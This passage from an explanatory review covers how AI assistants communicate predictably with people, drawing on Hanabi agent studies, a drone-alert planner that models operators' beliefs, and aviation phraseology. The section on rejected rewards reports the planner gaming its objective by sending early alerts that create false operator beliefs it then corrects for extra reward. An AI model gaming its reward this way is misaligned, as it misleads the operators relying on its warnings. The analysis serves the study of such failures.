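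The study also used the question about reliability to measure predictability. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In this newer study, 94 students played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow. They rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 6, and the averages were 4.1 for the human, 3.7 for Piers and 2.4 for Rainbow. On the item closest to predictability, the human and Piers both averaged 3.7, and Rainbow averaged 2.3.

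That is a large difference in favour of the rule-based agent, but Rainbow was a weak baseline. It had trained only with Piers, and agents trained with a single partner tend to play badly with anyone else.

Both comparisons also fail to separate the effect of hand-written rules from that of familiar play. SmartBot follows common human conventions, and Piers's designers derived its rules from human play, so people may have liked these agents because they played in a familiar way, regardless of how the rules were produced. Testing a network trained to play like people would help to separate the two explanations. Siu and colleagues mention one, piKL3, that reportedly achieved some of the best results with human partners, but they couldn't test it because its developers hadn't released it.

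### A learned agent that people liked

In 2025, they tested another kind of learned agent with 241 participants. The agent was trained with Off-Belief Learning, which controls how it interprets its partner's past moves. At level 1, the agent treats those moves as if the partner had made them at random, so a hint carries little beyond its literal content. At level 2, it treats them as the moves of a level-1 agent, and so on. The layers of the drone planner's model build on one another in a similar way.

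Higher levels develop conventions. Fukushima and colleagues tested five levels, each playing with itself. From level 1 to level 5, the chance that a played card would fail, based on literal information alone, rose from 7.8% to 24.1%, while actual failures fell from 6.3% to 2.4%. But each level builds on the one below, so separate training runs tend to arrive at the same conventions. In Siu and colleagues' tests, level-4 agents scored 24.2 with themselves and 23.9 with level-4 agents from other runs. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games with a bot that imitates people, even level 1 scored slightly higher than Other-Play, at 13.1 points against 12.2.

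Participants in the 2025 study played four games with each of two agents from a pool of eight, and rated each agent on teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities. Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings, above the rule-based agents. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings, so the study did not reproduce the clear preference found in 2021. This may be because the first study's participants were mostly experienced players, whereas only 93 of the 241 in the second rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7.

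Siu and colleagues then looked for agent properties that were associated with high ratings. They report most results with and without RandomBot, which plays so badly that it distorts the comparison. Without RandomBot, the correlation between a human-agent pair's score and the person's rating of the agent was only 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

Visibly irrational moves, such as discarding a card that the player already knows would fit, mattered more. Each extra percentage point of these discards was associated with a rating 9 points lower on the 35-point scale. This slope extrapolates beyond most of the data, since every agent except RandomBot made such discards on at most 0.5% of turns. Better evidence comes from a button that participants could press when a move looked questionable. Of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, 43% concerned a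 card already known not to fit. Agents rarely made that mistake when playing with one another.

Ratings were also higher for agents that used a wider variety of actions (a correlation of 0.30). An agent can vary its actions across a game and still be predictable at a given moment. If it hints when a hint is useful and plays when it has a safe card, a person who can see the table may still anticipate each move. Predictability alone doesn't make a good partner, since an agent that discards on every turn is easy to predict but plays very badly. Consistent with this, people preferred agents whose actions depended more on the state of the game.

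All these correlations rest on only seven agents, excluding RandomBot, although 241 people took part. Three of the seven were Off-Belief agents, so anything else those three had in common would also correlate with high ratings. Participants answered a question about whether each agent was predictable, but the study published only the combined rating, so it can't show whether people liked the Off-Belief agents because they could predict them.

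How predictable people find an AI teammate does not depend simply on whether it is rule-based or learned. The experiments fit the view that modelling the partner matters more. Off-Belief agents are neural networks whose individual decisions nobody can read off a list, but their designers wrote down how the agent should interpret its partner. Intentional's rules also contain an explicit model of the partner, while Outer's don't.

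### Predictable to whom?

Off-Belief agents do much worse with a partner that follows established conventions. Regular players on the same Hanabi site share a published set of conventions, and a bot called Will-Hanabi follows them. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) found that a level-4 Off-Belief agent scored 5.2 with this bot. They then had language models write Hanabi-playing programs from a plain-text description of the conventions. The programs ran without further help from the models. The best, by Claude Fable 5.1, scored 20.3 with Will-Hanabi, close to the 21.1 the bot scores with itself.

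The order reversed when the partners were bots trained on records of human games. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides these bots, whose style of play closely matches the records on two measures. The Off-Belief agent scored 19.7 with them, and the convention-following program scored 18.2. Explicit rules help a partner who knows them, but may be a slight handicap with one who plays differently.

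Chirra and colleagues got their best results by training a network through self-play while nudging it towards the moves such a program would make. One of these hybrids scored about 22 with both kinds of bot. The training deliberately made it predictable to partners who follow the published conventions, though its decisions are as hard to inspect as any other network's.

No people took part in these tests, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans. Bots trained on human games are also imperfect stand-ins for people. Siu and colleagues point out that such bots probably don't lose trust in a partner partway through a game and change how they play, as a person might.

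### From the card table to the control room

Hanabi players face the same basic difficulty as the drone operator. Messages are few and each uses up a limited resource, the sender can see things the receiver can't, and the receiver has to work out what a vague message refers to. Several differences between the two settings limit how far the Hanabi results apply to drone operation.

Hanabi agents act as well as communicate, and many of the moves that annoyed people were actions, such as throwing away a good card. Das and colleagues' assistant only talks, so its closest equivalent might be announcing a fault that the operator has just dealt with. None of these experiments measured how people react to that.

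The two Hanabi players also share most of the information that determines a sensible move, since both see the stacks, the discards and the hints given so far. A person can therefore make sense of a partner whose behaviour varies with the situation. The drone planner bases its wording on an estimate of what operators expect, but operators can't see that estimate. The Hanabi result on variety is therefore only weak evidence that operators would find the planner predictable when it keeps changing its phrasing.

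People may also misinterpret an agent's silence. With Eger and colleagues' agents, people occasionally played cards that no hint had pointed to. These plays failed 84% of the time, compared with the 72% implied by the literal odds, probably because agents that point out playable cards tend to leave unplayable ones unmentioned, and the people hadn't taken this into account. In a control room, an operator might instead read too much into silence, assuming that drone 2 is fine because the assistant hasn't mentioned it, when the assistant has merely run out of speaking time. The planner doesn't account for this because silence changes no beliefs in its model of the operator.

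The experiments put learned agents at more of a disadvantage than a workplace would, because participants played only a handful of games with an unfamiliar partner. Serious Hanabi players agree on conventions beforehand and review their games afterwards, much as flight crews brief and debrief. A crew with months of practice could learn how a neural assistant behaves, as long as its developers didn't retrain it in the meantime. But an instructor can teach hand-written rules before the crew's first shift.

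Hanabi players can also take as long as they like to interpret a hint. An operator under time pressure may choose the most obvious interpretation, which makes familiar conventions more valuable and subtle ones more dangerous.

There is little evidence from outside games. Attig and colleagues also gave their questionnaire to 182 people who checked facts with a chatbot and 133 drivers who used a trip planner for electric cars. All four versions of the chatbot ran on the same language model, and the drivers rated a single system, so neither study compares a rule-based partner with a learned one.

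A more direct experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could pause a simulation just before an alert and ask operators what the assistant is about to say, then pause it again just after and ask which reading it meant. The first answer would measure how well people predict the assistant, and the second how well they understand it, regardless of whether they like it.

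## What happens when the built-in model of the person is wrong?

An operator may misread an alert because the planner has misjudged what they expect. This is a case of misspecification, where the model of a person doesn't match the real person. Suppose drone 4's battery is low, and the planner's model assumes the operator has a prior of 0.8 for that fault, perhaps because a briefing mentioned it. But the operator has been worrying about drone 3's battery all morning, so their actual prior is 0.8 for drone 3's battery and 0.1 each for drone 4's battery and the wind.

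When the assistant says "Battery", the planner's equations predict that 0.89 of the operator's attention will go to drone 4, but with the operator's real priors, the same equations give 0.89 to drone 3. The operator's belief that drone 4's battery is low rises only from 0.1 to 0.2, while the planner's running estimate of that belief reaches 0.98. "Drone 4 battery" would have worked with either set of priors, because it can refer to only one fact.

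Repeating "Battery" would help, because once the operator has seen that drone 3's battery is fine, hearing the word again would send 0.69 of their attention to drone 4. But the planner has no reason to repeat it, because it already estimates that the operator is almost fully informed.

### How sure must the assistant be?

Consider again the six-step scene in which drone 4's battery is low throughout and the wind becomes dangerous at step 3. Announcing the battery in full delays the wind warning by one step, which costs 0.9 points of reward. "Battery" avoids the delay but leaves the operator less certain about the battery for six steps. That costs 6 × (1 − 0.98), or about 0.13 points, if the operator expects drone 4's fault, and 6 × (1 − 0.2) = 4.8 points if they expect drone 3's. Let q be the probability that the operator is the one expecting drone 4's fault, and D the cost of the delay.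 The short message pays when

$$0.13\,q + 4.8\,(1-q) < D, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{4.8 - D}{4.67}$$

With D at 0.9, the assistant must be about 84% sure of its operator to justify the short message. If the delay did twice as much harm, 64% would be enough. If no other warning is waiting, D is zero and the short message is never worth sending.

Doubt about the operator also makes the forecast matter more. When the assistant knows the operator, being brief is worthwhile if the chance of wind trouble is above about 15%. When it is only 95% sure of the operator, that chance has to be above 41%.

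Milder errors do much less damage. If the operator's prior for drone 4's battery is 0.6 instead of 0.8, with 0.3 for drone 3's, the short message still scores slightly better than the full one. It loses this advantage when the prior for drone 4 falls below about 0.58.

These figures assume that an operator who looks at the wrong drone never looks again. If they see that drone 3 is fine and check drone 4 one step later, the short message scores higher even with the wrong operator, at 9.2 points to 9.1. If the second look comes after two steps, the assistant needs to be only 48% sure. The result therefore depends heavily on whether operators can tell they have misread the alert. The mistake is obvious if drone 3's battery is at 90%, but at 25% an operator could take it for the problem the assistant meant.

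Das and colleagues acknowledge that their planner's effectiveness depends "crucially" on a realistic model of what the user knows. In their later experiment, participants found a matching problem after 95.3% of the incomplete alerts and 97.9% of the full ones. Their first click was correct 92.7% of the time, but would have been correct only 29.0% of the time if they had relied on the words alone. However, the briefings kept the planner's estimate accurate, so these figures show the effect of shortening alerts when the model is right. Nobody has run the experiment with people whose expectations point to the wrong drone. In the example, such an operator gives the right battery 0.11 of their attention, compared with 0.5 for someone with no expectations.

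### Assuming too much cooperation

A short message relies on the listener to infer what it leaves out. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied a similar risk with the roles reversed, where a robot watches a person and infers what they want. The robot has to assume either that the person is literal and just pursues the goal, or that the person is pedagogic and picks actions that also teach the robot what the goal is.

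In their example, the robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass, and sees someone take the pavement. A literal person who is allowed on the grass uses either surface equally often, so a robot that assumes the person is literal raises its probability that the grass is forbidden from one half to two thirds. A pedagogic person who is allowed on the grass would walk on it to show the robot that it is allowed, so a robot that assumes the person is teaching becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. That certainty is unfounded if the person was just walking to work.

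Milli and Dragan proved that assuming teaching when there is none never turns out better than missing teaching that is there. Write U for the payoff that the two share, with a first letter for the person and a second for the robot, each either P (pedagogic) or L (literal):

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does.

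The literal robot comes out ahead in this comparison partly because it makes its mistake with a more helpful person, so the comparison doesn't settle which robot to build. A designer would also need to know how often people teach and how much the robot gains when they do, much as the drone assistant needs q and D.

Milli and Dragan tested a literal and a pedagogic robot on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment. Each person had crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours could be safe or carry a penalty, so the robot had to choose among eight possibilities. Some participants earned points only for their own route, while others knew that a learner would study their route and earn them a bonus. The pedagogic robot did worse than the literal one with the first group, as expected. It also did slightly worse with the people who were trying to teach,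 although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

One reason may be that some teachers did not teach the way the model assumed. The pedagogic model described only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pedagogic robot should still have beaten the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

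Giving the robot a model that fitted the teachers much better didn't improve its accuracy either. A model can predict common behaviour well and still be wrong about which goal best explains an ambiguous action. Milli and Dragan compare two models of a person on a made-up dataset of nine observations. One makes the observed actions four times as likely as the other, but gives the true goals a lower joint probability (0.125 against 0.148).

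The cooperative assumption does help when it is true. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of tasks in which a robot that expects the person to teach it can determine the person's goal in one step, while standard inference cannot improve past a certain point. The paper demonstrates this on a simple block-building example.

### Small errors and wrong kinds of error

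*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats it as well known that the standard models for inferring goals from behaviour are wrong in most applications. Designers therefore need to know how quickly errors in the inferred goal grow as the model becomes less accurate. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that in any task with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can make the squared error in the inferred goal more than half its largest possible value. However, their proof relies on a hypothetical person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the robot happened to observe, which is unlikely in practice.

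They also proved a more hopeful result. Suppose that an action which becomes less likely as the goal shifts in one direction doesn't become more likely again as the goal shifts further. Under a formal version of this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,K$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred goal, $\theta^*$ the true one, K the average divergence between the person's modelled and actual behaviour, and c a measure of how strongly the condition holds. Halving the model's error then halves the limit on the damage.

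Tests in three grid mazes and a moon-landing game fitted this pattern. In one test, ten people flew the lander and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The robot's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily as its model of the pilot became less like a near-perfect flyer and more like these people. But Hong and colleagues had combined all ten people into a single imitation model, which removed the individual differences that had caused problems for Milli and Dragan's robot.

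In the drone example, the score drops by 0.67 points when the operator's prior for drone 4 is lowered from 0.8 to 0.6, and by 4.67 when the operator expects the wrong drone. *Human irrationality* (2021) likewise found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself. In one of its examples, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further off. A robot that assumes they looked ahead concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much.

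### What may a speaker take for granted?

In *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, Stacy, Li and colleagues present a model called the Imagined We, in which each partner imagines one joint mind directing them both. This mind can contain only common ground in the strict sense, meaning things that both partners know and know that they share. The speaker uses this common ground to predict what the partner will do on hearing a signal, then judges that action using private knowledge as well. *Overloaded Communication as Paternalistic Helping* describes the same division between prediction and evaluation.

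Stacy and colleagues tested their model on two simulated agents trying to reach a target that only one of them, the signaller, knows. The signaller can walk to the target, name its colour or shape, or give up. With nine items on the grid, every available word fits at least two of them. The model still earned 71.5% of the best possible score, against 3.7% for a version of RSA that could also choose to walk. It scored well because both agents worked out which of them could reach each item with less effort. A request for something red probably refers to a red item near the listener, since the signaller would have walked to one closer to itself.

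This assumes much common ground, including the map, the cost of each step and how the partners reason. The agents are never wrong about which facts they share. Stacy and colleagues did vary how deeply each agent reasoned, and the pair that did worst was a signaller who expected sophisticated reasoning and a listener who took words literally.

By this standard, the drone assistant could rely on a briefing that it and the operator had received together, but not on its assumption that the operator had looked at something. Das and colleagues' experiment met the standard because a fictional Mission Control gave the participant and the assistant the same briefing. On a real shift, though, the operator may have forgotten the briefing after an hour.

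### Hedging, watching and asking

An assistant that is unsure what type of operator it has can keep a probability for each type, but it has to keep the types separate. If an engineer averages the two operators in the example into one, the planner will choose the short message at 68% confidence instead of 84%. The average doesn't show that the operator who misreads "Battery" is also the one who didn't already know about drone 4.

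Some recent systems keep several possibilities open in this way. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) does so for the goals of people who share control of a robot, and 11 of its 12 users preferred its system to the alternatives. Users complained that one rival system "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". *MindZero* (2026) points out that waiting too long for evidence limits how much an assistant can help, while an early wrong guess can incur large penalties. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that estimates a user's memory limits from their behaviour and times its help accordingly, though its users were simulated. These methods do not help if the real operator fits none of the types under consideration.

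Measuring attention could narrow the possibilities. Suppose the two operators are equally likely and an eye tracker identifies the right one 80% of the time. One reading would leave the assistant just short of the 84% confidence it needs. Two readings that agree would raise its confidence to 94%, but only if their errors were independent. The errors may well be correlated, because someone can look straight at a number twice without taking it in. Milli and Dragan's warning also applies here, since a model that predicts gaze well may still be poor at inferring belief from gaze. Das and colleagues expect any estimate based on behaviour to be wrong sometimes. They suggest varying the estimate's accuracy separately from the assistant's confidence in it, to find out when people can still understand a short message.

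Asking the operator is a poor option in this example. The full sentence takes only one step longer than "Battery", so even a one-step question uses up the time saved by the shorter message. Bansal and colleagues cite an earlier observation that poor feedback forces users into laborious checking to establish common ground. Learning from what operators already do takes less of their time. If someone clicks on drone 3 straight after hearing "Battery", the assistant could follow up with the full message. The present planner can't do this because it doesn't observe the operator.

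### Planning for slow reactions

An assistant that follows the most cautious plan, sending full sentences every time, runs out of time as the fixed alarm did. In *Timing the Message*, Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train an assistant to cope with a range of reaction times. The assistant learns when to speak, on what topic and at what length. It then looks up a suitable phrase in a list that a language model wrote in advance.

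All the participants were simulated. They flew a lander past danger zones they couldn't see, drove past merging cars or worked in a kitchen. A language model estimated the word at which a listener would understand each message, and Hsu and colleagues left checking those estimates against real people to future work.

In the flying task, an assistant that ignored all delays succeeded in 22% of episodes. Success rose to 94% when the assistant allowed for the time it takes to say a message, and to 97% when it also allowed for the pilot's reaction time, but this last gain wasn't statistically reliable.

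Hsu and colleagues then trained assistants on pilots whose reaction delays varied around two steps, or roughly 0.6 seconds, and tested them at fixed delays. The table shows the wider of their two training ranges.

| Pilot's reaction delay (steps) | Success when trained on varied delays | Success when trained on that exact delay | Notifications per step, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 94% | 0.21 |
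| 1 | 98% | 98% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 96% | 97% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0% | 10% | 0.46 |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that no notification policy can fully make up for very slow reactions, and the low scores of the specially trained assistants support this. But the bell curve used for the wider range would give about 31% of the training pilots a delay of three steps or more, and the assistant still never succeeded with such pilots. It sent them about twice as many notifications, of which they followed at most 5%.

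These tests varied how quickly people reacted but not what they already knew, so they don't show how to protect an operator who is thinking about the wrong drone.

### When would anyone notice?

An explicit model has the advantage that its wrong assumption is written down. An engineer can look up the 0.8, change it and rerun the scene, but only after suspecting that it is wrong.

A wrong model of the operator may be hard to notice during a shift. The operator hears "Battery", sees that drone 3 is fine and may dismiss the alert as false. The planner's log shows a true message and a well-informed operator, because it contains only the planner's estimate of the operator's beliefs. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) calls this kind of mistake "Common-Ground Overestimation" and warns that people readily take silence for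 agreement. The planner has no input that would let an operator disagree.

Logging where operators first click after each short message would test the planner's model. If the model is right, about 89% of first clicks should go to drone 4, and two misses in a row should happen only about once in 80 pairs of alerts. A large, lasting error would show up within a few alerts. If the true figure were 78%, it would take around 60 alerts to establish the error at odds of 20 to 1, but the short message would still be worth sending.

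Temporary errors in the model are harder to catch than lasting ones. An operator's worry about drone 3 may be gone before the next alert, leaving no pattern in the log. Logging could expose a lasting error, such as assuming that operators remember a briefing all shift, but it can't prevent an operator from misreading a single alert at a bad moment. To prevent that, the assistant would have to send the full message whenever it was too unsure of the operator's state of mind. Das and colleagues' planner can't do this because it treats its estimate of the operator as certain.

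## What does building the vocabulary and model by hand cost?

A planner needs more than one model of the operator to guard against misread alerts, and someone has to write each one. The designers have already listed the messages, decided what each can refer to, set the point at which a reading counts as critical and chosen what to reward. The drawback Das and colleagues acknowledge is the hand-written lexicon, but for four drones that part probably takes the least work.

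### Writing the list and keeping it current

A lexicon is a table with a row for each message and a column for each fact. Suppose the drone lexicon has a full sentence for each of the 24 readings, a short message for each of the six attributes, a beep, and silence. The table then has 32 rows and 24 columns, or 768 yes-or-no entries, plus a duration for each message. A programmer can fill in nearly all of it with a short loop over drone numbers and attributes. Adding a fifth drone increases the table to 1,140 entries, but the programmer can use the same loop.

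A new sensor takes more thought. Motor temperature would need only four sentences and one short message, but someone would also have to decide what temperature signals trouble. Existing thresholds also need upkeep. Das and colleagues treat a battery as critical at 15% or below. If the fleet switches to batteries that run down faster, 15% may leave too little time to fly home, and the assistant's warnings would be accurate and clear but too late.

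The thresholds also imply a judgement about priorities. A reading is either critical or not, so a battery that is slowly running down counts as much as a rotor that has just failed. Das and colleagues suggest adding levels of urgency, but someone would then have to decide how much more urgent a rotor warning is than a battery warning.

The list stays short because every problem in it is one attribute of one drone. A collision course involves two drones, so the designers would need a fact for each pair, or six facts for four drones and 45 for ten. They would also have to think of the problem in advance. If they didn't anticipate a drone getting tangled in fishing line, the operator hears about it only once it affects the battery or altitude reading.

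### Twenty thousand ways to fill seven steps

The lexicon also determines how many sequences of messages the planner has to compare. A plan for n steps can start with a beep or silence, leaving n − 1 steps to fill. It can also start with one of six short messages, leaving n − 2, or with one of 24 full sentences, leaving n − 3. The number of plans is therefore

$$f(n) = 2f(n-1) + 6f(n-2) + 24f(n-3), \qquad f(0) = 1$$

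where f is zero for negative n. From one step upwards this gives 2, 10, 56, 220, 1,016, 4,696 and, at seven steps, 20,768.

| Steps | Plans | Time to check them at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20,768 | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | 1,914,016 | 1.9 seconds |
| 14 | 792,638,848 | 13 minutes |
| 21 | about 30 trillion | 348 days |

The speed is only an illustration, but each extra step multiplies the work by about 4.5 at any speed. If a step lasts roughly a second, this planner would take 13 minutes to plan what to say over the next 14 seconds.

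Adding vocabulary increases computation less than lengthening the planning horizon does. A fifth drone raises the seven-step total by only 23%. Adding short messages such as "Drone 4", one for each of the four drones, roughly doubles the total to the earlier figure of about 42,000. Accounting for uncertainty is also practical for short plans. Checking every plan against three possible operators and ten possible futures takes 30 times as long, or about 0.6 seconds at seven steps but more than six hours at fourteen.

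Das and colleagues used far more computing power than these figures suggest. They ran about 40 jobs at a time, each with at least 30 processor cores and 640 GB of memory, to complete 3,200 runs (800 scenes with four versions of the planner). Yet storing one number for each of the 24 readings at every step of all 20,768 plans takes about 28 MB. Even with a hundred possible values per reading, the total is less than 3 GB. The researchers kept every legal sequence and the full history of beliefs from each run, so the allocation probably reflects record-keeping and research code more than what a planner in a control room would need.

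For longer plans, Das and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo tree search, an approximate method that samples promising sequences and so is no longer guaranteed to find the best one. It also makes the planner harder to debug, because an odd message could come from a bad reward or from a search that missed a better sequence.

Reasoning about the listener can also take a lot of computation. For the drones, it means going through a table of 768 entries. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which a person places a few coloured symbols on a grid and the computer works out which pattern they have in mind. There are 17,976 possible patterns and 343 clues. By the paper's formula, the obvious way to interpret a single clue would take on the order of 100 billion operations. The system cuts this drastically by storing in advance which patterns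 fit each clue and which clues fit each pattern. But it still needs a complete list of patterns and clues, so the method can't yet handle a language in which people can say anything.

### Rewards that paid for the wrong thing

Das and colleagues' first design used a single function for both the changes in the world and the changes in the operator's beliefs. It was hard to debug, so they split it into separate parts for attention, belief and reward. They then tried two rewards that they later rejected. One paid for improvement:

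$$R_t = \sum_{p \text{ critical at } t} \big[b_t(p) - b_{t-1}(p)\big](\text{true value})$$

This reward led to the early alerts that Das and colleagues called gaming, though it looks sensible because it gives the assistant credit only for what the operator has just learned.

Summing the formula over time shows how the planner could increase its reward by alerting early. If a reading becomes critical and then keeps its value, the beliefs in between cancel out, so the total reward is the operator's final belief in the true value minus their belief in it just before the reading became critical. The planner therefore gets the most reward when the operator starts out most wrong. Suppose a battery is at 18% and about to drop to 12%, and the operator gives 12% a probability of 0.2. A full warning after the drop brings a reward of 0.8. If the planner first draws attention to the battery at 18%, the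 operator becomes certain of that figure, their belief in 12% falls to zero, and the later warning brings a reward of 1.0. The extra 0.2 comes from correcting a belief that the planner itself created. The cancelling also means that a warning in the last step brings as much reward as one in the first, which is a serious flaw in an alarm.

The other rejected reward was meant to keep operators informed during quiet periods:

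$$R_t = \sum_{p} b_t(p)(\text{true value}) \, \big[Cr_t(p) + \omega\big]$$

Here Cr is 1 for a critical reading and 0 for any other, and ω is a small amount given for every reading. With this reward, vague messages such as beeps scored well because they drew a little attention to everything.

Message length probably made this worse. A message draws attention only in its first step, so three beeps draw attention three times and a full sentence only once. If nothing is critical and the operator is 50% sure of the true value of each reading, three beeps raise all 24 beliefs to about 56%, a total gain of 1.44. A full sentence raises one belief to 100%, a gain of 0.5. The formula therefore scores the beeps higher, although an operator would hardly feel better informed after hearing them.

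Das and colleagues say that small values of ω caused the problem and that larger ones worked better, though about as well as leaving ω out. This is puzzling because a larger ω in the printed formula gives *more* weight to the readings that aren't urgent. Their explanation of the failure may be incomplete, but anyone can see the discrepancy by reading one line.

An explicit reward therefore mostly requires the time of people who can recognise bad behaviour. The early alerts showed up in a dozen trial runs because they were common. About 89% of the time, twelve runs would miss a fault that appears in one scene in a hundred.

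### A vocabulary in long use

Aviation has far more experience with hand-made vocabularies. Pilots and air traffic controllers talk in standard phrases, such as "climb and maintain four thousand", which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes and updates. The phrases use fewer than 1,000 words, and each word has a single meaning. ICAO also has to consider how the words sound. Wynne explains in *The Psychological Reality of ESP Processing* that controllers say "climb" because listeners could confuse "ascend" with "descend". The drone lexicon contains nothing about how messages sound, and the planner assumes that operators never mishear one.

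*Linguistic Analysis of English Phraseology and Plain Language in Air-Ground Communication* (Lopez, Condamines and colleagues, 2013) compared the examples in two phrase manuals with about 22 hours of radio traffic in France. Not counting proper names, spelling letters and words that occurred only once in the traffic, the manuals had 301 nouns and the traffic had 147, with 95 in common. Roughly two-thirds of the manuals' nouns came up at most once in 22 hours, because the situations that call for them didn't arise. A safety vocabulary has to include such words, and someone has to write them, teach them and keep them up to date. The traffic also had 52 nouns that the manuals lacked, more than half of them everyday words such as "problem", "question" and "help".

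Speakers often depart from the standard wording even when it covers the situation. *An Analysis of Approach Control/Pilot Voice Communications* (Prinzo, 1996) examined nine hours of traffic at three US facilities and split it into elements, such as a call sign or an altitude instruction. Controllers departed from the standard at least once in 40% of their 6,300 elements, and pilots in 59% of their 5,900. The standard was strict enough that "say your speed" counted as two departures from "say airspeed". The pilot figure is weaker evidence because pilots aren't obliged to use the same phrases as controllers. In a small check, two coders agreed on the type of departure only 70% of the time.

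Most departures from standard phrasing do no harm. Prinzo cites an earlier study of 47 hours of traffic in which pilots repeated fewer than 1% of clearances incorrectly. Many departures omit what the listener can work out, as the drone planner does. Pilots often drop part of their call sign, for example, and controllers can often recognise them by voice and from the radar display. Prinzo suggests that people omit words and group numbers to save time on a busy frequency. They lose that time if someone has to call back to ask what they meant.

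Pilots and controllers have continued to use non-standard phrases. In IATA's *Pilots/Air Traffic Controllers Phraseology Study* (2011), an airline-industry survey of 2,070 pilots and 568 controllers, 44% of pilots said they encountered such phrases at least once per flight, according to Travelers United. *Putting It Into Words* (Werfelman, 2012) reports that non-standard phrases and the use of local languages "routinely" cause misunderstandings, but that accident reports rarely cite them as a cause. *Common Deviations from Standard Phraseology among Indonesian Pilots and Air Traffic Controllers* (Gharibnavaz and Agustina, 2026) still finds deviations in routine operations.

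In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Standard Aviation Phraseology Design*, Zhang tested how standard phraseology affects listeners. Forty French-speaking pilots heard standard and non-standard messages, pressed a key when they had understood, replied, and then carried out the instruction in a flight simulator. Non-standard messages slowed them down and led to several different interpretations. The statistical evidence is thin, with a p-value of 0.0497, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

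A machine with a fixed lexicon wouldn't slip into loose wording as these speakers do, but it would still face situations its lexicon doesn't cover. ICAO accepts that no set of phrases can describe every circumstance, and tells pilots and controllers to use plain language when no set phrase fits.

Wynne's examples show that plain language can help or fail. At LaGuardia airport in New York, a controller didn't understand why an Aeromexico crew kept climbing until another pilot explained that the crew was fighting wind shear and would do what it had to. In Chicago in 2010, a controller told a LOT crew with smoking brakes that they "might want to pull into the pad". The crew didn't respond until the controller said "just stop".

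A suitable phrase doesn't help if the speaker doesn't use it. In 1990 the first officer of Avianca flight 52 told controllers that the aircraft was running out of fuel, but he never used the standard words to declare an emergency, although the captain had told him to say they had one. The controller assumed the aircraft had enough fuel to land. It crashed, and 73 people died.

A short, accurate term doesn't help a listener who doesn't know what it implies. In 2012 a pilot in South Carolina reported "no gyro", meaning he had lost his gyroscopic instruments. The controller didn't understand the implications and directed him to make another instrument approach, during which he lost control and crashed. A lexicon can record that "no gyro" refers to failed instruments without recording that the pilot now needs an airport with better visibility.

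The list of phrases is still growing. *Aviation English as a Global Lingua Franca* (Kim, 2026) recommends more standard procedures for abnormal situations, but warns that limited knowledge of the job also makes communication unsafe. The Flight Safety Foundation has reported proposals for new phrases to cover medical emergencies and laser strikes on aircraft.

### Replacing one spoken command

The aviation system most similar to the drone assistant is TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system in airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS II plays a spoken command from a fixed list, such as "Climb, climb", and displays the required rate of climb or descent. *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a leaflet from the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA), describes how one of these commands went wrong.

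The command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" told pilots to slow their climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute, but only the display showed which. It was the only command whose words didn't make the manoeuvre clear, and also the most common, accounting for up to two-thirds of the total. Monitoring in Europe found as many as 23 cases a year in which pilots responded wrongly by climbing or descending faster, which made the situation worse.

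The drone planner's vague messages also rely on the operator to read the true value from the display. TCAS displays showed pilots the right response, and some still did the opposite. The European aviation safety agency (EASA, 2009) responded by telling crews to always check the display. It also had to explain that the word "crossing" in another command was only information and didn't call for a change of speed.

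The lasting remedy was to replace the old command, which had four possible meanings, with "Level off, level off", which always means 0 feet per minute. The drawback is that some aircraft now level off hundreds of feet before reaching their assigned altitude, although IFALPA says that conflicts with other traffic don't become more frequent. Some pilots who obeyed the old command had also flown through their assigned altitude. Clearer wording alone would not have solved that problem, but the new command did.

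Version 7.0, with the old command, had been mandatory in Europe since 2000. New aircraft there needed version 7.1 from March 2012 and older ones by December 2015, while ICAO's worldwide deadline for older aircraft was 2017. Besides the wording, EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists faults in the logic for reversing a command as a reason for the update. During the changeover, pilots had to check which version an aircraft carried to know what they might hear. A drone company could update its software much faster, but its operators would still have to learn the new words.

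### Where the other messages come from

Designers need a realistic list of alternative messages because a gap can distort how the modelled operator interprets the others, as with the missing short message for wind.

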